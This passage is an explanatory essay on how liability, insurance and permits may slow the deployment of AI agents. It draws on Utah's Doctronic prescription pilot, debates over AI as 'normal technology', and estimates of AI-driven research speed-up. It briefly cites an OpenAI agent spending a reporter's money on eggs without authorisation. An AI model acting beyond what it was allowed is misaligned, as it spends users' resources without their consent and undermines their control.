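# Liability, insurance and permits as limits on the speed of AI agent deployment

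## How liability, insurance and permits can delay a technology that works

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending messages, buying goods or filing forms, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents can already do a good deal of work that firms and public bodies do not yet let them do unsupervised. One explanation is that agents still make too many mistakes. Another is that someone must be liable for the harm an agent causes, someone must insure against it, and in some fields an authority must first allow the agent to operate. People who study AI disagree about whether these requirements will matter for months or for decades, and the answer affects any forecast of AI's economic effects.

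AI prescription renewals in Utah involve liability, insurance and permits. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there through an AI chatbot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the process. The patient confirms their identity, and the chatbot asks about medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. About 190 drugs are eligible, excluding controlled substances.

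Doctronic's AI agent seems to judge prescription renewals fairly well. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. When the agent declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. However, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors.

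Even so, in July 2026 human doctors still reviewed every order. The main obstacle was Doctronic's agreement with the state rather than the company's own caution, since Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase.

Some of that delay is the time officials need to find out whether the technology works. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, but first-pass agreement in the pilot was 91%. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that standard, and even the 97% would narrowly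 miss it.

The *developer* makes the AI model, and the *deployer* is the firm or person that puts it to work. Doctronic built its agent and also runs it for patients, but Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expected that at first a handful of developers would supply general-purpose models and many other firms would buy agent labour from them. *Capability* is what AI can do, *deployment* is its use in a given setting, and *diffusion* is the spread of that use through the economy. An agent that judges refills as well as a physician has the capability. It is deployed when it sends refills to Utah pharmacies on its own, and diffusion happens when clinics across the country let agents do the same. The *deployment lag* is the time between AI being able to do a task and people using it for that task.

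### Liability: payment after harm

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that has already happened. Weil and colleagues explain that American law generally applies a negligence rule, under which people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others. Someone who sues must show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would have prevented the injury. A clinic that switched on a renewal agent without checking whether it screened for drug interactions might well lose such a case. But much harm involves no negligence. Reasonable people limit what they spend on safety, so some accidents happen even when everyone takes due care, and the victims bear the loss.

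Under product liability, the seller pays if a defect in the product caused the injury, and the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. A defect can be a departure from the intended design, a design that had a reasonable and safer alternative, or a missing warning. The law comes closest to liability without fault when a product departs from its design, but Weil and colleagues point out that this category fits software badly because one copy of a program rarely differs from the next. Claims about design and warnings depend on weighing risks against costs, much as negligence claims do.

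Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer also pays for wrongs that its workers commit in the course of their jobs, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. An AI agent is not an employee, but Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend the doctrine to agents that act for a designer or user. A deployer would then pay for an agent's faulty act, just as a pharmacy pays when an assistant hands over the wrong tablets. A later section covers how far courts have adopted any of these approaches.

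### Insurance: pooling the losses

Few firms like to risk a ruinous bill, even when the chance is small. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. On average, ten will have a claim each year, costing $10 million in total, or $10,000 per firm. If the claims are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed $20 million in a year. An insurer can therefore charge each firm somewhat more than $10,000, hold a modest reserve, and pay every claim.

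If all 1,000 firms run agents on the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model that hits them all in the same year, the average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Pooling no longer spreads the risk, so the insurer must either find capital on that scale or refuse the business. Insurers call these correlated losses. Weil and colleagues expect reliance on a few developers to create this sort of risk, and compare it with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update from one security company disabled computers at firms around the world. A later section covers the further tests that determine whether insurers can price agents' risks at all.

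### Permits: approval before use

A permit is any official approval, licence, waiver or exemption that a system needs before it may operate. Under liability rules, an agent can start operating and the responsible party pays if something goes wrong, so the cost depends on how much harm the agent does. A permit requirement delays harmless agents as well as dangerous ones until an official has determined which are which. Delaying harmless agents is a real drawback, but it may be justified where money cannot compensate for the injury.

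Doctronic needed a permit because American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to a contract. This agreement does not affect liability. Under the rules in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients keep all their usual rights to sue, and a licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. Before enrolling its first patient, a company must also either hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical risks or show that it can insure itself. A company with enough money to insure itself therefore does not need an insurer's consent.

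### When a friction sets the pace

A friction can be expensive without delaying deployment. Suppose a hospital chain needs three years to find insurance for an agent and four years to reorganise its clinics around it, and can work on both at once. It would deploy the agent after four years, even if insurers halved their time. The reorganisation is the *rate limiter*, the slowest necessary step, so only shortening it would bring deployment forward. Cutting it from four years to two would gain only one year, however, because insurance would then be the slowest step.

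The result depends on the two steps running in parallel. If a cautious board refused to spend money on reorganisation until it had an insurance policy, the chain would wait seven years, and each month saved on either step would shorten the wait by a month. Much of the disagreement over these frictions is about whether firms do the legal and financial work alongside everything else or before it.

Having too few patients can delay a deployment even when officials act quickly. Under Doctronic's revised agreement, each group of medicines leaves the first phase, in which doctors review prescriptions, separately, once it has reached 250 prescriptions and the state approves. An agreement can last at most three years, including extensions. A group with six refills a month would reach only 216 in that time, so it would never leave the first phase.

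Frictions also differ in how they affect adoption. Some delay its start by a fixed period, some slow its spread once it has begun, and some put a permanent ceiling on the share of firms that adopt. In the invented figures below, adoption without friction rises by ten percentage points a year until it reaches 80% of firms.

| Share of firms using agents | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
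| No friction | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Two-year fixed delay | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Half the speed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Ceiling at 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In year four, the delay and the slower spread give the same figure, and the ceiling has no visible effect yet. An observer with a few years of data could easily mistake one of the three for another. The slower spread and the ceiling both give 40% in year eight, and after that the slower spread continues to rise towards 80%.

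Utah's programme delays deployment, slows its spread and, for now, limits its scope. The delay comes from the phase of full review. Spread is slower because each agreement covers one named company and one described product, though officials can keep signing agreements. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three further approvals in October 2026. The programme's scope is limited because it excludes controlled substances, but the Office of AI Policy says that it excludes nothing permanently.

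### The deployer's decision

Even with a permit in hand, a firm may hesitate to let an agent act alone. Take a chain of clinics that could hand its prescription renewals to an agent. It gains by deploying if

*S > L + M + W*

where all four amounts cover the same number of tasks. *S* is the saving: everything the chain stops paying when people stop doing the work, including claims over their mistakes, less the cost of running the agent. *L* is the expected liability for the agent's own mistakes, which is the number of errors times the average harm times the share of that harm the firm ends up paying. *M* is the insurer's margin, the part of the premium above expected claims. *W* is the cost of waiting for permission or cover, such as the application itself and the wages of doctors who must check every renewal in the meantime.

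An agent that makes fewer errors than people can still raise a firm's legal costs if the firm has to pay for a larger share of the harm. In another invented example, people make 100 errors in 100,000 tasks and the agent makes 20, and each error does $10,000 of harm. If the firm pays for 10% of the harm when a person errs and 60% when the agent does, it pays $100,000 with people and $120,000 with the agent.

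| Per 100,000 tasks | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 |
| Total harm | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Share the firm pays | 10% | 60% |
| Firm's liability | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Harm left with others | $900,000 | $80,000 |

Harm falls by 80%, but the chain's liability rises by 20%. Patients are far better off, though their gain doesn't appear in the chain's accounts. Because the agent makes one-fifth as many errors, the chain's liability would stay the same if the share of harm it pays for rose to 50%, five times the old share. Above 50%, the safer option costs the chain more in liability.

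The rise is still only $20,000, or 20 cents a task. If the agent saves $2 a task in staff costs, liability alone will not stop the chain from using it. But if an insurer unfamiliar with agents charges twice the expected claims, its margin adds another $120,000 and leaves only $60,000 of the $200,000 staff saving. If permission and double-checking cost $70,000, the chain is better off leaving the work with people, although none of the three frictions would have outweighed the saving on its own. Their costs add up even though delays that run at the same time do not. A larger chain could spread the $70,000 over more renewals and go ahead. A chain that would save money with the agent today may still wait if it expects premiums to fall next year.

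Several things make such a rise in the paid share more likely. An agent can record every question, answer and action, whereas a hurried human decision may leave no trace that a lawyer could use. The defendant is also more likely to have money. Weil and colleagues note that some drivers could not pay a judgment against them, and that liability will tend to move from drivers to manufacturers as cars drive themselves. A deployer also cannot count on avoiding liability by disowning its software. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

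There are also reasons to doubt it. The same records may show that the agent followed a sound protocol, and a firm that has cut errors from 100 to 20 has a good argument that it took reasonable care. Many losses are too small to sue over, such as the $31.43 of a reporter's money that an OpenAI agent spent on eggs without authorisation, one of Haykel's examples. In American cases over crashes of self-driving and partly self-driving cars, makers mostly escaped liability until August 2025, when a jury found against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Firms can also try to disclaim liability by contract. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out in March 2026 that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system, although Utah's office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

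There is almost no case law on AI prescribing. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that a doctor who signs a prescription normally bears, and that courts had mostly not had to decide. An insurer still has to set a price. In the example, expected claims for the agent are $20,000 if the firm pays for 10% of the harm and $120,000 if it pays for 60%. An insurer that cannot tell which share is right has good reason to base its price on a figure near the higher one.

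## The case that these frictions will hold agents back for years

A clinic whose insurer prices for the worst case might delay deploying its agent for a year or two. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The technologies they call "normal" include electricity and the internet, which both changed the economy a great deal, but slowly.

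### AI as normal technology

Their argument begins with the gap between inventing a technology and using it. In their terms, invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion is the adoption of those products by people and firms. Benefits and harms come from use, so even if a laboratory doubled the pace of invention, they might arrive only slightly sooner.

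Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety slows the later steps. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways in which organisations predict what individuals will do and act on the prediction, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex machine learning was rare, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that diffusion in such uses lags innovation by decades, and that safety is a major reason.

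Their example of what can go wrong is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. The more inputs a model has, the harder it is to catch such errors before anyone relies on it.

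Regulators often enforce this caution. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and forecast that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". Caution also slows improvement of the product. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing itself, because lost games hurt nobody, but driverless cars had to gather experience on real roads over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents that book travel or serve customers face a milder form of the same problem.

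Outside dangerous work, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption mostly to habits and organisation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

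Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about the thesis. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In medicine, these limits include malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation.

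### How much of that delay is legal

Much of this argument would stand even if nobody could sue over an AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the layout and ways of working of electrified factories held them back. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still name the speed of human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. If firms look for insurance while they reorganise, and reorganising takes longer, insurance does not set the pace of deployment. Someone could accept that AI will take decades to spread and still think that liability, insurance and permits account for none of the delay.

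Legal frictions matter to this argument mainly through its premise about high-consequence work, and the evidence for that premise is weaker than it first looks. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when it failed, so neither liability nor regulation had kept it out. Agencies may also still use regression because nobody can predict reoffending very well, so a complex model does little better than a simple one. If so, they aren't falling behind by keeping it.

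The evidence is also old. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, calls it a relic of the 2010s. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a vendor millions, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT needs none of that. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption.

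Narayanan and Kapoor read the data differently, citing an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is probably due to different doctors being asked different questions, so neither figure is strong evidence.

Even the higher figure would be weak evidence about agents. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, signs off on it and is responsible for it, so the law treats the case much as it did before. In Utah, a doctor could ask a chatbot about a prescription renewal without the state's agreement, but Doctronic needed that agreement before its chatbot could issue one itself. The point about bold users is a good objection to treating liability and insurance as limits, since a firm willing to take risks can go without cover. The objection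 is weaker for permits, which bind bold and careful firms alike.

Programming has changed faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest. *AI as Normal Technology* held that people still needed to write most of a product's code by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code. The reply also objects to comparing AI with the personal computer, because smartphones and social media spread in years rather than decades. Yet it concedes that institutions absorb AI slowly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about the labour market of 2035.

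Programmers need no licence, and they can usually test code before it does any damage. Agents would spread quickly in programming if permits and liability matter where they apply, but also if agents simply do best at work that is easy to check. Their fast adoption there therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, including learning and working on its own. They say so in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and in *What will be left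 for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework only "unless and until" some such break occurs. High scores on most existing benchmarks do not count against their view, because both sides expected AI to reach expert level on them soon.

These tests concern the whole worldview, not just its legal part. The joint statement also acknowledges that AI may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability, but hospitals would not use an agent that unreliable even if no law barred it. A better test uses tasks that agents already do at least as safely as people. If regulators and firms let agents do such tasks alone within a year or two, the premise about high-consequence work is wrong, even if the rest of the economy changes slowly.

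The argument applies only to people who follow the rules. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Liability, insurance and permits could therefore slow a clinic's use of agents without slowing a criminal's.

### When nobody will insure the agent

Gregory Allen expects insurance to restrict American firms much sooner, in 2027. He makes the case in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He writes that for many and perhaps most businesses, "activities that cannot be insured are effectively prohibited".

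His example is Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies wanted to stop most of the world's tankers from carrying it. They used sanctions to cut the ships off from protection and indemnity insurance, which pays the victims of spills, collisions and damage to ports. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance before a ship may dock. A tanker that could not unload Iranian crude had no reason to load it, so Iran's exports plummeted without anyone boarding a ship.

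Allen expects AI adoption to slow, and in the worst case to stop, if insurers exclude AI from more policies at the next round of renewals. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot show they have the relevant cover. Insurers are now getting regulators' approval to exclude AI from standard policies, and the specialist policies that might replace them are still few and small. Cyber insurance went through the same sequence and took about 20 years to mature.

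The tankers, however, could not unload without showing the terminal proof of insurance. Nobody asks most firms for such proof when they deploy an agent. Utah does ask, but it lets a company insure itself instead of buying cover. The comparison also overstates the effect of insurance, because the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in the same year, so lost cover can explain only part of the fall in exports.

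Allen's own evidence suggests that many firms will carry the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees of the previous 12 months, and its competitors offer similar terms. The main exception is for intellectual property claims. According to the CSIS paper, large customers routinely accept liability terms that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because otherwise they would have to do without the best models. Those firms know what risk they are taking on, but others may not. According to an industry report that Allen cites, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. A firm with such a policy may learn what it covers only when it makes a claim.

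Allen also reports an objection from the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey. They think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Allen answers that his proposals would bring that market sooner, perhaps by decades. That is a fair defence of the proposals, but it doesn't settle whether firms will stop using AI in the meantime. One proposal is for governments to license private bodies that verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the research.

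The argument looks most plausible for a small supplier whose customers require proof of insurance, or for a firm that one large loss could bankrupt. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 million loss has an expected cost of $5,000. A company worth $50 billion can ignore that risk, but the owners of a company worth $2 million could lose everything. Some of those owners will still take the risk, because the victims would bear the $3 million that the company couldn't pay.

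When policies renew in 2027, some firms will get policies that exclude AI and similar firms will not, so their use of agents can be compared. If the firms with exclusions withdraw their agents, or put people back in charge of approving each step, Allen is right about them. If both groups expand their use of agents at the same rate, a lack of insurance raises a firm's risk but does not stop it from using them.

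### Professions and the rules they already have

Insurers hold back because they cannot price the risk, but a profession whose work an agent could take over may want to keep it out even when the risk is low. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, posted on LessWrong soon after ChatGPT's release, argues that government responds to professionals and managers because they staff the civil service, fill Congress and donate to campaigns. They could easily ignore earlier warnings about automation, but ChatGPT let them try at home a tool that might replace them. The post predicts that once machines visibly take over some kind of professional work, officials will come under pressure to act, though the stated reason may be child safety or bad medical advice rather than jobs. Officials could ban AI from certain professions, extend occupational licensing or make developers liable. The post predicts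 that the resulting rules would be poorly designed but would together slow deployment.

A commenter doubted that any such coalition would hold together, because AI promises gains to nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens. Washington also fears losing ground to China, and technology companies have money and influence. Slowing AI greatly would take a new federal law, which would need the support of the House, the Senate, the president, the courts and the bureaucracy, so the industry could block it by winning over just one of them.

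The poster replied that no new law was necessary, because agencies could stretch the powers they already had. The poster cited the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, which an agency had imposed without a new vote in Congress. The example helps both sides, because the ban lasted for most of a year before the Supreme Court struck it down in August 2021.

The argument is stronger where restrictions are already law. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, warn that rules against the unauthorised practice of law may keep consumers from using AI for legal help. Lawyers who want to keep those rules only have to block a repeal, and the many hurdles that would help technology companies stop a new law also help lawyers keep an existing one. Kapoor and colleagues value the extra time that slower change can provide, but they criticise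 people who defend existing professions and procedures for their own sake, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example.

The LessWrong post gives neither a date nor a size for the slowdown, and its author called the scenario vague. The scenario would be less plausible if agents took over much of a profession's work and the rules did not tighten. There is a little evidence of this in Utah, where state officials used their discretion to let a company's chatbot share in prescribing, a closely guarded professional power. They still kept a physician's name on every prescription.

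## The case that they will barely change AI timelines

Utah relaxed its prescribing rules for one company at a time. Some economists expect governments to relax restrictions far more widely once AI can do most kinds of work, because keeping them will be too expensive. Other forecasters think the rules may keep agents out of clinics and courts for years, but that AI will keep improving because developers can use agents in their own research. Both groups conclude that liability, insurance and permits will barely change AI *timelines*, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability or economic effect. But the first group expects agents to spread quickly, while the second group's argument holds even if they spread slowly.

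### Will the rules give way?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers whether AI that can replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as rich economies grow today. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and puts the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Regulation is one of nine objections it examines, and it defines regulation broadly enough to include firms' refusal to let AI work unsupervised because they fear liability.

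They take the objection seriously. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that a government can find the data centres where it happens, which makes AI easier to regulate than it looked a decade earlier. A visible disaster could also frighten people into acting. But they expect AI that replaces labour to be worth far more than any other recent invention, so firms would have strong reasons to evade restrictions and governments to repeal them. States also compete with each other, and if better AI brings military advantage, each government will doubt that its rivals are holding back.

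Enforcement would also get harder as algorithms improve. Erdil and Besiroglu cite one estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given computer vision result every 9 months, and another that they did so every 16 months. At those rates, the same result would need between a sixteenth and about a fifth of the original computing power after three years, so regulators would have to watch many more people.

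They therefore expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Arms control has been imperfect, and some countries built nuclear weapons anyway because they wanted them badly. Countries had less to lose by restricting nuclear power. Nuclear power also has its own liability law, which a later section covers.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw their historical evidence from the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the government had given up and repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research group where both worked,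 likewise says that rules could slow AI but probably could not halt it indefinitely.

The ban on exporting machinery is a poor guide to the effects of liability, insurance and permits. It was meant to keep machines from foreigners, and foreign governments had no reason to enforce it. Liability and permits apply to users in their own country. A hospital cannot hide an unapproved prescribing agent from its regulator while openly billing patients. The smuggling of machines also shows that people evaded the ban, but not how much it delayed the opening of foreign mills.

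Competition between states has a similar weakness. It gives a government good reason to allow data centres and large training runs, but that government can still require a doctor's signature on every prescription. The people who would gain from repeal also don't always decide whether it happens. As agents improve, the saving *S* in a clinic's decision grows and can outweigh a high insurance premium, but if officials refuse to issue a permit, the clinic can't use the agent however much it would save.

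Even a permanent ban on some uses of AI might not prevent explosive growth, according to a model elsewhere in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. If the law reserves a quarter of all tasks for people and AI does the rest at almost no cost, everyone moves into the reserved quarter, and each of those tasks gets four times as much labour. The abundance of everything else doubles output again, even if tasks substitute poorly for one another, so world output rises eightfold in total.

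Eightfold growth works out to about 30% a year if it takes eight years, but only 11% if it takes 20. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and could keep growth below their threshold.

Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict is also about whether regulation would block explosive growth, while most forecasters need to estimate when that growth would arrive. A rule that postponed it from 2035 to 2040 would not have blocked it, but five years is a long time for a worker choosing a career or a government planning its pensions. Someone can accept everything Erdil and Besiroglu say about regulation and still expect liability and permits to delay AI's economic effects by that much. A later section covers how growth models represent such a delay.

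### Agents inside the laboratory

In *Updating my AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from December 2022, Matthew Barnett wrote that he had previously imagined a 20-year delay from regulation and now thought 3 to 10 years more reasonable. His median date for transformative AI was 2047, though he leaned towards a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated delays or unrelated catastrophes. He defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 30% in a year or an event of similar importance, and added that AI could well become "highly competent, general, and dangerous" long before it had that effect on output.

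A commenter on the post went further, and thought regulation would substantially affect when firms deploy AI broadly but hardly affect when AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. By that time, people might still be doing most of the economy's work, even though AI could in theory do it. Another participant found this surprising, since a tax on AI chips would slow progress fairly directly. The first commenter agreed that rules aimed at development would slow dangerous AI, but thought they would be much harder to bring about than rules that stop AI from replacing workers.

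Liability, insurance and permits mostly restrict uses of AI that affect other people. When a developer's agents write and test its own training code, their mistakes mostly waste the developer's own time and computing power. The developer owes nobody damages for that, so its expected liability, the *L* in the clinic's decision, is close to zero. It doesn't need an insurance policy to show customers, and it usually doesn't need a permit. So an agent is worth using if it saves the developer anything at all, years before a hospital could use the same model unsupervised.

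Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates the length of this gap in *My AI Opinions*. He gives even odds that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. His median estimates are that AI will then take ten years to actually do half of those jobs, about half as long as personal computers took to spread, and four years to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields. By his estimates, superhuman AI will probably exist before AI of ordinary human ability has finished spreading.

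Alexander thinks that if this diffusion takes longer than ten years, regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He doubts it will take that long, because regulation delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and because AI can build a safety record in jobs that need no approval. He partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that diffusion is very hard, but disagrees with them about whether that limits what AI can do in the meantime.

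### How much AI speeds up AI research

There is good evidence that AI capability is still rising quickly, at least for some kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold while a company waited two years for a permit.

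Research also takes judgement, and models are weaker at that. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer whose agents write excellent code may still have to wait for human researchers to decide which experiments are worth running.

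That limits what faster coding can do. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day as before they had AI help. In an analysis that METR (2026) hosts, Thomas Kwa estimated what this does to research with the formula

*U* = [*β g*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>

*U* is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output. *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, *g* is how much faster AI makes an hour of coding, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can replace other work. When *σ* is close to 1, the formula reduces to *U* = *g*<sup>*β*</sup> and researchers produce *g* times as much code. Eight times as much code then means 2.8 times as much research if coding used to take half of researchers' time, but only 1.7 times as much if it took a quarter. If code cannot replace other work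 at all, researchers who spent half their time coding can use at most twice as much code as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Google DeepMind's experience fits the lower end of that range. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, however, its chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

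Anthropic appears to have sped up more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI is probably responsible for some 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

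Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that the acceleration is clear only in data that include models Anthropic has not released. If he is right, anyone who judges AI by the agents that clinics and banks are allowed to use is seeing old, heavily restricted models, and will tend to underestimate what developers have.

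Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks AI must make research labour much more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers find better algorithms by combining their own labour with experiments that need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the squares of two and three. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

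Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Both this and the tenfold estimate are hard to reconcile with the 2.8 from Kwa's formula, unless coding took up nearly all of researchers' time or the models improved a great deal over the summer. The tenfold estimate also rests on a chain of assumptions that starts from an uncertain twofold estimate, so a small change in that starting estimate greatly changes the result.

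Records of real work, which is messier than a test even at companies that build AI, point to a smaller effect. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google recorded internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Yet insurers and regulators played no part in that shortfall. If Naam is right, AI's help with research will compound more slowly, and AI will have advanced less by the time a clinic gets its permit, but liability, insurance and permits will not be the reason. To show that these frictions slow capability, a critic has to identify something developers need from the outside world that liability or permits prevent them from getting.

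### Money from customers

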